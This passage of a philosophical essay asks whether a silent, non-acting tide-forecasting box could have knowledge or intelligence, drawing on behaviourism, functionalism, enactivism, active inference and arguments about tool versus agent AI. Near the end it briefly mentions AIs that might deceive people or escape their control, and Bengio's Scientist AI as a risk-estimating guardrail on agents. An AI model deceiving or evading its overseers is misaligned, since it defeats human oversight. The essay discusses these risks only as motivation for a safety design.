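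He also accepts that further evidence could overturn the conclusion. Suppose that X-worlders, unlike us, also emit "W-waves", and that these decode into gloating that the V-waves have fooled the Earthlings and that nobody on their planet feels any pain. We would then doubt that their brains work as ours do. The only principle Putnam treats as beyond revision is that a being in the same state as a person in pain *in all relevant respects* is in pain, and we have to find out which respects are relevant. He says we should not invent further relevant differences where we have no reason to suspect them.

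This answers the evidential question for beings like the X-worlders, since they would not need to do anything to show their pain. However, scientists could trust the decoder only because ordinary people had told them its results were right, and it would be much less reliable for a creature with a very different brain. In this respect knowledge is easier to detect than pain. An engineer who thinks she has decoded the silent harbour box can check without any report from it, by writing down the tide heights she reads from its circuits on Monday and comparing them with the tides on Tuesday.

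### The Weather Watchers

Even if any one mental state can stay hidden, it doesn't follow that all of them can stay hidden at once. Any coin might be counterfeit, but there could be no counterfeits if nobody had ever minted a real coin. Stout's *Behaviourism*, which defends the doctrine against Putnam, makes a related point about pretending. An alien spy's pretence counts as pretence because at other times he means what he does. If it covered everything he ever did, it would simply be how he lived. Putnam's X-worlders can pretend about pain because they are sincere about most other things.

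In *Mental Reality* (1994), Strawson imagines the "Weather Watchers", whom Stout describes as creatures whose great interest in life is the weather. The young move about, but as they grow older they take root and slow down until they stop moving. The adults have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, but they are constitutionally incapable of any behaviour as we normally understand it. We can imagine ourselves sitting still and watching clouds, with thoughts and feelings about them, which raises the question of why there couldn't be beings who live like that all the time. In a stricter version, the creatures are rooted from the start.

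The strict version is harder to accept than it looks. When we imagine sitting still, perhaps we draw without noticing on having walked in the rain and being able to get up if it started. The story also stipulates the creatures' beliefs and desires without explaining how they came by them, so it bears only on whether acting is part of what a mind is, not on the developmental question.

Even if the Weather Watchers are possible, they need not be intelligent. A creature could feel warm sun and cold rain for a century without learning that a certain kind of cloud brings rain. The story bears on intelligence only if we add that they notice such patterns, form expectations from them, are surprised when the rain doesn't come and revise their expectations. They then have a learned world model, which they use in reasoning. This reasoning makes them intelligent, and it is less clear what the sensations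 contribute.

Strawson proposes that only a being capable of experience has any mental properties at all. He compares the beliefs of someone in dreamless sleep to a Beethoven quartet on a compact disc that nobody is playing, where the music is in the room in one sense but the room is silent. On this view, the harbour box has no mind unless there is something it is like to be the box, however well it forecasts. Strawson says he is expounding an intuition, not arguing for it. He also grants that everything that matters about content as a cause can be present without consciousness, and he cites pocket calculators as devices that carry out rational procedures without any understanding of rationality. So someone could accept his view of minds and still hold that intelligence, in the sense of good reasoning from evidence, doesn't require experience.

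A more familiar example of Strawson's also suggests this. A philosopher can't see how to reconcile four claims that all seem true. She goes on holiday, spends her days swimming and walking, and gives the problem no thought. When she returns to it, she sees at once which of the four she should doubt. Something in her seems to have worked it out without her doing or experiencing anything that we would call working it out. Strawson reports that people who tie content to experience are unmoved by such cases because they regard what went on in her as mere mechanism. They may be right that it was mechanism, but it still solved the problem.

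One could object that thinking is a kind of action, in which case the Weather Watchers are very active. According to *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017), Strawson later argued that few mental events are actions, because we don't intentionally control which judgements or ideas our thinking will produce. On his view, we can only set ourselves to think and prepare the mind to receive what comes. The dispute is partly about the word "action". A creature is still a passive agent as defined earlier if its thoughts change nothing it will later observe, whether or not thinking counts as an action.

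Putnam, reviewing *Mental Reality* for the *London Review of Books*, counted it among books with which he disagreed "wholly or in large part". He still praised its clarity and called it a genuine contribution to philosophy. A philosopher can therefore reject behaviourism, as both men did, without accepting the rest of Strawson's picture of the mind.

### Would they act if they could?

Stout replies to the super-Spartan example that to be in pain is to be *disposed* to behave in certain ways, and that someone can have this disposition without ever acting on it. The super-Spartans would scream if they had no reason to keep quiet. He extends this to people who are physically unable to act. A sugar cube wrapped in cellophane will not dissolve in water, but it is still soluble, because it would dissolve if the water reached it. In the same way, a surgical patient given a paralysing drug but no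 working anaesthetic is in pain, because she would scream if she could.

This works well for the patient but not for the Weather Watchers. Cellophane is not part of the sugar, and we know exactly what unwrapping a cube involves. But a strict Weather Watcher has no muscles to release and no nerves leading to any, so someone would have to add them, and what it then did would depend on how they were connected. The same thought of rain might raise a branch, lower it or do nothing. A case that Strawson uses for another purpose illustrates this. Surgeons move a sleeper's brain into a machine that turns neural activity into coloured lights, so a brain that would normally have produced speech produces patterns of light instead. To say which connections would let a Weather Watcher express its *own* wish for rain, we must already know which of its states is the wish. The inner state then determines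 what the creature would do, so the disposition can't be what makes that state a wish for rain.

Stout also responds to the case of beings with no disposition at all to show pain. To call a pain unbearable is to say that the sufferer can't put up with it quietly, which is a fact about behaviour. He suggests that pain itself might be the state that is unbearable in its extreme forms, so it would make no sense to say that these beings are in pain. Even if this is right about pain, it doesn't carry over to knowledge, which has no extreme form that forces people to act. Someone can know the date of the Battle of Hastings perfectly well without any urge to mention it.

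Other defenders change what counts as a disposition. Besides dispositions to act, Owens (2014) includes dispositions to think and feel, and the Weather Watchers have plenty of those. Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, argues that behaviourists could escape the circle of beliefs and desires in the scarf example if they could refer to the causal bases of dispositions, meaning whatever inside a person makes the dispositions hold. Both proposals make behaviourism more plausible by including what goes on inside, but they leave little of the idea that we can define a mind from the outside.

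Functionalists accept inner states, but most still require outputs. They define a mental state by what typically causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it helps to produce. A Weather Watcher's states have causes and interact with one another, but they produce no behaviour. This matters much more for desires than for beliefs. The belief that it is raining still comes from seeing rain, combines with other beliefs and leads to new ones, so it keeps most of its role. But if wanting rain never leads to action, something else must distinguish it from merely expecting rain, perhaps being pleased when it comes. The harbour box seems to need only something like beliefs, so it can do without action more easily than the Weather Watchers can.

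In 1980, David Lewis offered functionalists a way to allow for exceptions. He imagined a madman whose pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach and makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers, but doesn't bother him. Lewis held that the man is still in pain, because he is in the state that normally plays the role of pain in human beings. Since this account depends on what is normal for the kind, it can include a paralysed person. It can also include adult Weather Watchers, if the same states guide the movements of their young. But if no member of the species has ever moved, there is no normal link between these states and movement to which individuals could be exceptions.

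Lewis saw that a being might be mad, alien and unique at once. Its state would then not play the right role in itself, in us or in others of its kind, so he concluded that he could only deny that it could be in pain. The silent harbour box is close to this case, as it doesn't behave, isn't human and may be the only one ever built. Lewis also considered comparing a being with other ways it might easily have turned out. This would support the claim that a box knows about the tides if it nearly had a display but the budget ran out. But it seems strange that whether the box knows anything about the tides should depend on how close the engineers came to buying a screen.

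A behaviourist can also complain that these stories assume what they are supposed to prove. If having a mind is a matter of being disposed to behave, then "a mind with no such dispositions" describes nothing, and anyone who says we can imagine one is simply denying behaviourism. According to Stout, Strawson accepts that his examples beg the question but thinks they still help to articulate the dispute. Putnam instead replies that behaviourists had claimed for thirty years that some stories which seem to make sense are absurd at a deeper level, but had never produced a convincing example, or a way of detecting the absurdity that didn't amount to "untestable, therefore nonsense".

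Putnam's objection succeeds against the behaviourists, because they claimed a connection so strict that no exception was even conceivable. It has less force against someone who claims to have discovered that intelligence consists in dealing with a world. That person can treat the Weather Watchers as chemists treat a coherent story in which water turns out not to be H₂O. The story doesn't worry chemists, because they never claimed to have learned the composition of water from the meaning of the word. Stories like that of the Weather Watchers show that "intelligent but inactive" is not a contradiction in the way that "married bachelor" is, but they don't show that anything could actually be both.

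### When an unused state is knowledge

If some inner states count as knowledge even though nobody uses them, we should be able to say which ones. The silent box has states that vary with the tides, but that alone doesn't distinguish it from the harbour wall, which is wet to a height that also varies with the tides.

Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, looks for a purely physical definition of knowledge that he could use to determine whether knowledge is accumulating in a region of space, without first assuming that the region contains an agent or a computer. If his robot vacuum cleaner had built up a detailed model of human psychology, for example, he would want to know before it did anything with the model, and without relying on the machine's own answers, since it might deceive him.

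An obvious candidate is *mutual information*, the amount that one thing's state reveals about another's:

I(R; E) = H(R) + H(E) − H(R, E)

Here R is the region, E is its environment and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose the tide is equally likely to be at any of eight heights, and the box is equally likely to be in any of eight internal states, one for each height. H(E) and H(R) are then both 3 bits. If the box always matches the tide, only eight combinations are possible, so H(R, E) is 3 bits and the mutual information is 3 bits. If the box's state has nothing to do with the tide, all 64 combinations are equally likely, so H(R, E) is 6 bits and the mutual information is 0.

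Mutual information is too broad a measure of knowledge, because nearly everything shares a great deal of it with its surroundings. Light that has bounced off the earth leaves minute traces on a rock in orbit, so the rock carries an enormous amount of information about human affairs. Flint then considers counting only digital information, such as the bits in a computer's memory. This excludes the rock, but a camera that records everything in view would count as knowing more than a person who forgets most of what she sees and understands the rest. The value people place on knowledge seems to depend more on being able to use information than on having a lot of it.

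In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint therefore tries a definition based on use. He lets an agent spend time in one environment, moves it without warning to another, and compares how well it does there with how well it would have done if it had been there from the start. Written as a formula, the agent's knowledge of its original environment e is

the average, over similar environments e′, of V(e′ from the start) − V(e′ after a move from e)

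where V is how well the agent performs. For example, a go-kart with a camera sees a right-hand bend ahead and prepares to turn. If someone swaps in a left-hand bend at the last moment, the kart takes it badly, and worse than if it had seen that bend coming. It had committed itself to a fact about the track, which is what Flint takes knowledge to involve. A simpler kart drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course. The swap costs it nothing, so it had no knowledge of the bend. If that simple kart also carries a recorder that saves every reading from dozens of sensors, it still drives in the same way, and its score is still zero. The test thus deals with the recorder, which the information measures could not.

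The test also measures things other than knowledge. A kart that wore its tyres down on a rough track would do worse after a move than one that had spent the same time on a smooth track, but worn tyres are not knowledge. A kart with a false belief about the next bend may be just as committed as one with a true belief. The test also misses knowledge that holds everywhere. Someone who has learned Newton's laws loses nothing by moving to another town, so she gets credit for them only if the comparison includes places where they are false.

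Flint rejects the definition because of a different example, in which the crew of a sailing ship draw an accurate map of a coast and the ship sinks before anyone uses it. No action ever depended on the map, so by this test no knowledge accumulated on board. Yet a visitor to the ship could have watched the map taking shape, and Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that it was knowledge just because nobody used it later. The silent harbour box fails the test for the same reason. It does nothing in its own harbour and would do nothing in any other, so the difference is always zero. The box with a display would get a positive score, because its forecasts would be wrong for a while after a move.

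One reply is that someone *could have* used the map. Flint anticipates this by imagining that the ship is heading, unknown to the crew, into a storm that is certain to destroy it. He would still say that knowledge accumulated and then went down with the ship. This defeats the reply only if "could have" means there was a real chance. A sugar cube about to fall into a fire will never dissolve, but it remains soluble until it burns. Likewise, a navigator would have steered better with the doomed map than without it, however certain the storm was.

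Charlie Steiner, commenting on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, suggests that we count a map as knowledge before seeing anyone use it because we know the world contains sailors who can read maps. To work this out from the arrangement of atoms in the parchment, one would also have to model the surroundings and consider who might find the map. This probably explains why we call the map knowledge. It is less satisfactory as an account of what knowledge is, because it implies that a map could stop being knowledge if all its possible readers died, even if the map itself stayed the same.

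Another commenter on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* points out that someone could retrieve the recorder too, so if the sunken map contains knowledge, the recorder does as well. The two differ in how much computation a reader has to do before the contents are useful. The commenter proposes defining knowledge relative to a reader. A parchment holds knowledge of a coast for a navigator to the extent that she can adjust her steering to the coast by looking at the parchment alone. Ten thousand hours of video taken from ships would hold less knowledge for her than a map, because she would have to keep sailing without its help while she watched.

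By this standard, the harbour box holds a lot of knowledge for an engineer with the design documents and almost none for a passing sailor. But an encyclopedia also holds knowledge for its readers, and it doesn't know anything. To say that the box *knows* the harbour, we need to find something inside the box that reads what it holds.

### A reader inside the box

Ruth Millikan has argued since the 1980s that a thing can represent something only through a *consumer*, a mechanism whose job is to use the representation. Beavers slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, and other beavers dive. In her account, the slap means danger because diving at the sound helped beavers only when there really was danger, and those occasions explain why beavers still dive when they hear it. A sign's meaning depends on how the world has to be for its consumer to do its job in the normal way.

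This need not rule out silent systems, which have nobody to send signals to, because the consumer can be part of the same creature as the mechanism that produces the sign. A thing can also have a job that it never carries out. Millikan's example is sperm, nearly all of which fail to fertilise an egg although that is what they are for. Likewise, the sunken map is a map of the coast even though its readers drowned, because mapmakers make maps for navigators.

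In the silent box, one part holds an estimate of the harbour's present state. A second part uses that estimate to predict Thursday's tide, and on Thursday a third compares the prediction with the pressure gauge and adjusts the model. These parts use the estimate, and they do their job properly only when it matches the harbour. So on Millikan's theory, the estimate can be about the tides even though the box never sends anything out. A plain recorder has no such parts, so the only possible consumer of its tape is a person who later plays it back.

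However, on this theory a mechanism gets its job from its history. Engineers gave the parts of the box their jobs, and natural selection did the same for the parts of a beaver. Selection can't favour a way of using beliefs unless it affects survival or reproduction, so strict Weather Watchers, whose thoughts never affected anything outside their heads, would have no evolved consumers for those thoughts. This difficulty disappears if the young ones move about, because their beliefs could have helped them at that age. The theory also implies that an exact copy of the box that came together by chance would represent nothing, even though it would forecast the tides just as well. Millikan accepts this kind of consequence, but many philosophers think it counts against her theory. It is easier to accept as a claim about the box's purpose than as a claim about its intelligence.

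### Does a rock compute the tides?

A more radical objection is that inner organisation may be so easy to find that everything has every organisation. Putnam, the main founder of functionalism, turned against it and argued in a 1988 book that every ordinary physical object carries out every possible computation of a simple kind. A few years later, John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar under some description of the movements of its molecules.

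Putnam's method describes a rock as going through the same sequence of states as a machine. Suppose the machine alternates between two states, "high" and "low", over four periods. The rock's exact physical condition never repeats, because it is always warming, cooling and wearing away, so it is in a different condition in each period: r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If we define "high" as being in r₁ or r₃, and "low" as being in r₂ or r₄, the rock goes from high to low to high to low, just as the machine does. The same method would work for a longer list of states.

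Putnam argued that only a system's inputs and outputs, if it has any, limit how its inner organisation can be described. Any object with the right inputs and outputs would then count as having any inner organisation that fits them, and functionalism would collapse into the behaviourism it was supposed to replace. This would defeat the claim that the silent box, which has no outputs, models the harbour. That would be just one way of describing the box, and the wall it is bolted to could be described the same way.

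David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the method describes only what the rock happened to do. To really carry out a computation, a machine must also be able to go into the right next state from other states and with other inputs. The definition of "high" as r₁ or r₃ doesn't cover what would have happened if the rock had been a little warmer at noon. Chalmers also showed that this requirement isn't enough by itself, because an object with a reliable clock and a dial with several settings has enough dependable structure to be interpreted as any machine of this simple kind that has no inputs.

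A similar method works for machines with inputs, such as Flint's recorder. Each possible series of observations produces a different complete recording, so an interpreter can pair each recording with the state that a forecasting machine would have reached after the same observations. Whatever the next reading is, the recorder will move to a recording paired with the correct next state. On this description, the recorder is running the forecasting program, even though it never calculates anything.

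Chalmers's solution is to require a separate physical part for each component of the organisation. Suppose that the box has one component for the tide, which can be high or low, one for the wind, which can be calm or strong, and one for the ferry, which can be on time or late. The ferry will be late if the tide is low or the wind is strong. To have this organisation, a system must have three separate physical parts, and the rule must hold for all eight combinations of their states, including those that never come up. An engineer can check this by setting the tide component to "low" and leaving the wind component at "calm", which should change the ferry component to "late". In the recorder, each stretch of tape keeps an old reading, and altering one does not change the others. A rock would have to contain three regions that happened to affect one another in this way. With a hundred two-state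 components, the rule would have to hold for about 10³⁰ combinations, which no rock is going to satisfy by luck.

This reply explains what the information measures left out. A recorder may hold more information about the harbour than a model, but only the model has parts that affect one another in ways that correspond to how tides, wind and ferries are related. Chris Leong, commenting on Flint's essay, proposes looking for the simplest frame in which a collection of particles represents some fact. Putnam relied on something similar when he required the decoding of V-waves to be fairly simple. The engineer would have to do all the forecasting in order to decode a rock, but only needs to know which component is which to decode the box.

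Chalmers's test can't establish what the organisation is *about*. Strawson describes a program that models the economy of Panama and would work equally well, under another interpretation, as a model of the wind around the Outer Hebrides. He concludes that neither the program nor a brain in which no experience is going on has content of its own. The harbour box, however, has a gauge in the water of one particular harbour, and readings from that harbour have been correcting its model for years. This connection doesn't give the box the *intrinsic* content that Strawson is looking for, but there is no obvious reason why knowledge of a harbour should be independent of the harbour.

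A system could meet all these conditions and still not be very intelligent. In the 1870s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed a machine that predicted tides with wheels and pulleys, each representing one of the regular influences of the sun and moon. Its parts affect one another in the right way, it was built for the purpose, and someone can check its predictions against the sea. Few people would call it intelligent, because it learned nothing and its designers had done the thinking. The silent box learned the harbour for itself and could presumably have learned a different one, which is a good reason to rate it above Thomson's machine. How intelligent the box is would then depend on how much else it could have learned in the same way, and that question makes sense even if the box is never connected to a siren.

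## Intelligence as interaction with a world

People who think intelligence is a way of dealing with a world would not rank the silent harbour box much above Thomson's machine, because nothing that happens in the harbour matters to the box and it never finds out what would follow if it acted. Some of them say acting is part of perceiving or understanding, which answers the constitutive question. Others say a spectator can't acquire certain knowledge or skills, which answers the developmental question. People who hold this view say much less about the evidential question.

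### Enactivism

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced enactivism in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They argued that an organism "enacts" its world, meaning that what it perceives depends on what it does and needs. They rejected the view that the senses deliver data, the brain builds an internal copy of the world, and only then does the creature decide what to do. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) explains that enactivists judge perception by how skilfully an agent engages with its surroundings, not by how accurately it represents them. By that standard, the box does not perceive the harbour skilfully, because it represents the harbour very accurately but does not engage with it at all.

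Enactivists often start from a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sugar is food only for an organism whose metabolism can use it, and the bacterium needs food because it must keep rebuilding itself or die. Humberto Maturana and Varela called this self-production *autopoiesis*. Because the bacterium can fail to rebuild itself, events can go well or badly from its own point of view, and enactivists think that meaning begins there. By contrast, seawater might corrode the box's case for years without anything inside registering this as bad.

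Rafiee and Sutton, following the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, argue that an agent's goals and needs also determine what is relevant. Any two mornings in the harbour are alike in countless ways, and the agent's goals and needs determine which similarities matter. But the box can do some of this without needs. It learns to track the wind and ignore the colour of the passengers' coats, because only the wind improves its forecasts. The enactivist can answer that the engineers chose accurate forecasting as the standard, so the wind is relevant to them, not to the box.

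The same answer counts against most machines that act. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether it does so by its own standards. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, so it does evaluate its behaviour, but a programmer normally defines the reward. Hadfi (2018), in *Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, tried to address this by building an enactive agent and comparing it with a standard reinforcement learner. Each agent searched a small maze for food. The standard learner was rewarded for reaching the food, while the enactive agent placed a value on its own movements: +10 for a step forward, −1 for bumping into a wall and −0.3 for a turn. It recorded which movements tended to follow which, and learned to bump into walls less often.

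When both agents could look only a very short way ahead, the enactive agent scored between 50 and 60 and the ordinary learner about 20. The enactive agent did worse as Hadfi let it use longer sequences of movements, because these took a long time to try out and trapped it in poor parts of the maze. Both agents acted, so the experiment doesn't show what a spectator would lack. Hadfi calls the enactive agent's motives intrinsic, but he chose the numbers himself, so a strict enactivist would say that the agent had no more at stake than the harbour box.

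Having something at stake is also different from acting on one's surroundings. Strawson's rooted Weather Watchers presumably live on sunlight and rain, and can wither. If so, they maintain themselves and things can go badly for them, although they never do anything about it. If enactivists count taking in light and water as interaction, then their requirement is that an intelligent system be alive, and a creature could meet it while remaining a pure spectator in every sense relevant here.

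### Seeing as a skill

Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë (2001) argued more specifically that seeing is something we do, and that it depends on mastering how sensory input changes as we move. When you move your eyes to the left, everything in view shifts to the right. When you turn your head, the slight differences in a sound's timing and loudness between your two ears change, which helps you locate it. A fine cloth produces a pattern of vibration that depends on how fast your finger crosses it. O'Regan and Noë called such regularities *sensorimotor contingencies*.

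A system might know these regularities without ever having moved anything. Suppose the engineers mount the box's camera on a motor, let the harbourmaster steer it, and feed the motor's position into the box. After a few months the box could predict exactly how the view will shift when the camera turns. If mastery only means knowing how input depends on movement, there is no obvious reason why the learner must control the movement. Whether real animals can learn this way is a separate question, which a famous experiment tested with kittens.

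Rafiee and Sutton present a stronger version of the claim, in which perceiving is itself a skilled activity. This is hard to reconcile with people's ability to recognise what is in a photograph shown too briefly for their eyes to move. A defender can reply that the viewer is relying on skills she acquired by looking around, and that she knows how the picture would shift if she moved. That is plausible, but it makes seeing depend on what she could do and how she learned to do it, rather than on what she is doing at the time.

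### Active inference

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, explains both perception and action with a single quantity. Roughly, an organism acts and revises its beliefs to keep its observations from being surprising. The surprise of an observation o is −log p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the organism's model assigned to it. An event that is certain has a surprise of 0, and using base-2 logarithms, an event with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits.

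Calculating p(o) exactly would mean adding up every possible cause of the observation, which is usually impossible. As *The fetus/infant* explains, organisms are therefore supposed to minimise a quantity that they can calculate and that is never smaller than the surprise. It is called *variational free energy*:

F = −log p(o) + D(q ‖ p(s | o))

Here, s is the hidden state of the world and q represents the organism's current beliefs about it. D measures how far those beliefs are from the ones that the observation and the model together justify, and it is zero when they match.

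Suppose a machine looks after a dock. Its model gives a probability of 0.1 that the sluice is open. The water rises with probability 0.9 if the sluice is open and 0.1 if it is shut, so the overall probability of rising water is 0.18. When the water rises, the surprise is about 2.5 bits. If the machine still believes that the sluice is probably shut, D is about 0.5 bits and F is about 3.0. Given the rising water, it should consider the sluice equally likely to be open or shut. Revising its belief accordingly reduces D to zero and F to 2.5. Further revision cannot reduce F for this observation, because the water did rise. But the machine can shut the sluice. If the water then stops rising, the next observation has a probability of 0.82 under the original model and a surprise of only 0.3 bits.

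There are two ways to close the gap between a model and the world. A review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the book's statement that we can change our minds to fit the world or change the world to fit the model. To plan, an agent uses *expected* free energy, an estimate of how surprising and uncertain things will be if it follows a given course of action. This explains why agents explore. In the book's example, a reader's eyes move along the line because this will reveal the next words.

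Defenders of the idea that agents avoid surprise deny that such an agent would do best by sitting in a dark room forever. They argue that an organism expects to be fed, warm and in its usual surroundings, so a dark room would soon surprise a hungry person. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* observes that a cave bat will stay in dark caves while a human will look for other humans, because their bodies give them different expectations. Such expectations function as desires. The dock machine "expects" the water to stay level in much the same sense that a thermostat expects 20 degrees.

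In these terms, the silent box does half of what an organism does. It lowers its average surprise by improving its model, but it can't act to reduce the surprise that remains. Some versions of the theory don't allow the two halves to be separated. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* describes a "constitutive coupling" of brain, body and environment. According to *A tale of two densities*, the model an organism uses does not exist outside the organism's adaptive actions and its choices between them. But the same passage says that the organism realises its model through action "and changes in internal states", and the box's internal states change too. The box's model also exists in parts that an engineer can test one at a time, as Chalmers required. The claim in *A tale of two densities* is about how the theory describes living things, and it doesn't follow that every world model must take that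 form.

*The Problem of Meaning* applies the theory to machines. It argues that what a computer processes means something to the computer's users but nothing to the computer. It proposes that the drive to minimise expected free energy could serve as a machine's own standard of success, so that its surroundings would mean something to the machine itself. It also raises the objection that a program following these equations might model an autonomous agent without being one, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence, and that a real autonomous agent might need a material body.

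### Meaning, goals and correction in AI

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, contrast the models inside living things with what they call passive AI, systems such as text and image generators that learn from data somebody else collected. A living thing has to use its model to predict and control how its actions affect its senses. It can therefore intervene on its surroundings and test its best model, which Pezzulo and colleagues think is "essential to the development of genuine understanding". As worded, this claim is about how understanding develops. *Shared worlds, shared minds* likewise says that organisms develop intelligence through active interaction, and adds that an action such as an eye movement typically comes before every sensation.

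Rafiee and Sutton use an example from Mariel Goddu, Noë and Thompson to give a different account of what passive systems lack. A system that has watched enough traffic lights can predict the order of the colours. Its predictions don't help if the light breaks or someone needs to stop the traffic, because it has learned the pattern without learning how anyone could change it. Rafiee and Sutton call this a difference in kind, not accuracy. That seems too strong, because a system that had watched thousands of broken lights, and engineers repairing them, might predict very well what happens next and what an engineer should try. It is harder to say how much it could learn about interventions it never saw.

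In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous amounts of human writing, can do a wide range of tasks. But they argue that a system trained only on human writing lacks a way to correct it, and will become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. A system trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People got past such ideas by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds when the results went against them. Silver and Sutton make a similar argument about rewards, that an expert who scores a cake recipe by reading it can't reward it for being better than she realises, whereas someone who eats the cake can.

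This is a good argument about where data comes from, but it doesn't count against the harbour box. The box corrects its forecasts using readings from its own pressure gauge, not people's opinions about tides. An echo chamber results from learning about the world only through other people's beliefs. A passive system with its own sensors avoids this, but it might still happen to an active system that talked only to people.

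Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, made a more radical case in Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. He said that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and that a thing without one is merely a "behaving system". Patel suggested that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token, or piece of text. Sutton replied that this isn't a goal, because predicting the tokens doesn't influence them and so doesn't change the world. He said we can't credit a system with a goal "if it's just sitting there predicting". This is a constitutive claim about intelligence, so it rules out the harbour box by definition.

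Sutton's other complaints don't apply to the box. He told Patel that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen, and that it makes no lasting adjustment when a conversation goes in an unexpected direction. He said that someone who models the world makes a prediction and then sees what happens, so there is a truth to learn from. The box does this every day. Sutton also allows that knowledge can be about "which events will follow other events", as well as about the results of one's actions. By his account, then, the box could have knowledge, test it and keep improving it, but it still wouldn't be intelligent because it wouldn't want anything.

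Whether intelligence requires goals depends partly on how the word is defined. Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. But a system can have the computational part without a goal or a way to act. If an engineer gave the box a goal and a siren, it would already have nearly everything else it needed to protect ships well. Sutton's argument is more persuasive about early language models. Silver and Sutton themselves report that many newer ones also learn by trial and error, for example by running code and seeing whether it works. "Just sitting there predicting" therefore no longer describes those models well.

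### Choosing what to think next

Even a sealed predictor has to choose what to compute. It could refine its estimate of the wind, reanalyse last winter's storms or work on Thursday's tide. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that only calculates and reports probabilities and never looks for the best course of action. He suggests that it might manage its own operations badly, because it couldn't weigh consequences to "select the best thought to think next". It would then be safe but useless. If he is right, a powerful predictor must already be something of an agent that acts on its own thinking.

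A "tool AI", such as a route planner, only provides information and leaves the acting to people. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that such systems will be less intelligent than agents as well as less useful, because the methods that choose actions can also choose how to think and learn. Using such methods, a program can decide which parts of its input to focus on, how long to work on a hard case, which examples to study and which new data to request.

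A learner that chooses its own observations can need far fewer of them. Suppose it wants to find the depth at which a barge runs aground, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it observes random depths, it will need on the order of a thousand observations. If it can choose, it can test the middle of the remaining range each time, rule out half, and finish after ten trials. Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are never worse than tools, which is that an agent can always decline to act. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof shows that being able to act is an advantage, but not that a system without this advantage has no intelligence.

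Gwern's examples are not all actions in the same sense. Trying the barge at a chosen depth changes what happens in the harbour, whereas going back over last winter's recordings changes nothing outside the box. Gwern replies that there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only layers that the algorithm can control to a greater or lesser extent. This is true, so we have to say where we are drawing the line. If we draw it around the part of the box that schedules the computing, then the memory belongs to that part's environment. The scheduling part requests last March's recordings and gets them back, so what it receives depends on what it does, and it is an active agent. It is equally correct to draw the line around the whole box, in which case the box is still passive.

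A harder case is a box that can choose between its sensors. If it can't process the camera and the microphone at once, it must choose which to use at each moment. The choice doesn't affect the harbour, but it changes what the box observes next, so the box is active by our definition. Similarly, eye movements leave the scene unchanged and alter only what the viewer sees. Anyone who thinks that perception requires action of this kind should therefore accept that a sealed box on a wall could meet this requirement with an internal switch.

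If choosing a thought counts as interaction, intelligence may well require interaction, but a silent box can have all it needs without acting on anything outside itself. If it doesn't count, the argument from inner action gives no reason to think that spectators lack intelligence. Neither answer helps the enactivist, who wanted to show that intelligence involves dealing with a *world*. Inner action also can't gather new information from outside, as outer action can. By reviewing old recordings, the box may find a pattern it had missed, but it can't get information about the harbour that never reached its sensors.

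AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems, shows how much inner action can achieve. Silver and Sutton present it as an early product of learning from experience. It began with about a hundred thousand proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by trying out steps in a formal proving system that checks whether each step is valid. But the proving system is also software, so the two programs can be seen as a single system that got better at mathematics by thinking and checking its thoughts. Sutton himself told Patel that mathematics is more like computation or planning, whereas in the empirical world one has to learn the consequences.

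It is less clear that a predictor must choose its thoughts by weighing their consequences, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2016. Gwern counts *attention* as a kind of action. In a language model, attention is a calculation that sets how much each part of the text influences the next step. But the model computes these weights with a formula it learned in training, without forecasting what will happen if it attends to one word instead of another. Language models became very capable by predicting a fixed body of text, which is strong evidence that a predictor can achieve a lot without deliberately managing its own thinking. Later training that rewards models for reaching correct answers has improved their reasoning considerably. Choosing thoughts therefore seems to help intelligence a great deal, but the evidence that it is necessary is weak.

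### Understanding without goals

Some researchers want to build a system that understands the world but has no goals, which Sutton would therefore not consider intelligent. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed one in 2025, called Scientist AI, because they feared that AI systems with their own goals might deceive people or escape their control. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. The design combines a world model, which produces theories that would explain the available observations, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Neither part is supposed to try to bring about any particular outcome.

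*AI and World Models* (2026) explains that Scientist AI would give several possible answers with their probabilities rather than commit to a single theory. Suppose someone asks whether opening a lock gate will ground a ferry. One theory of the currents, with a probability of 0.7, puts the risk at 1 per cent, and a rival theory, with a probability of 0.3, puts it at 40 per cent. A system that used only the more probable theory would report 1 per cent, while one that averaged over both would report nearly 13 per cent. Bengio hopes to use such estimates as a guardrail for a separate AI agent, which would have to submit each proposed action to the Scientist AI for a risk estimate before acting.

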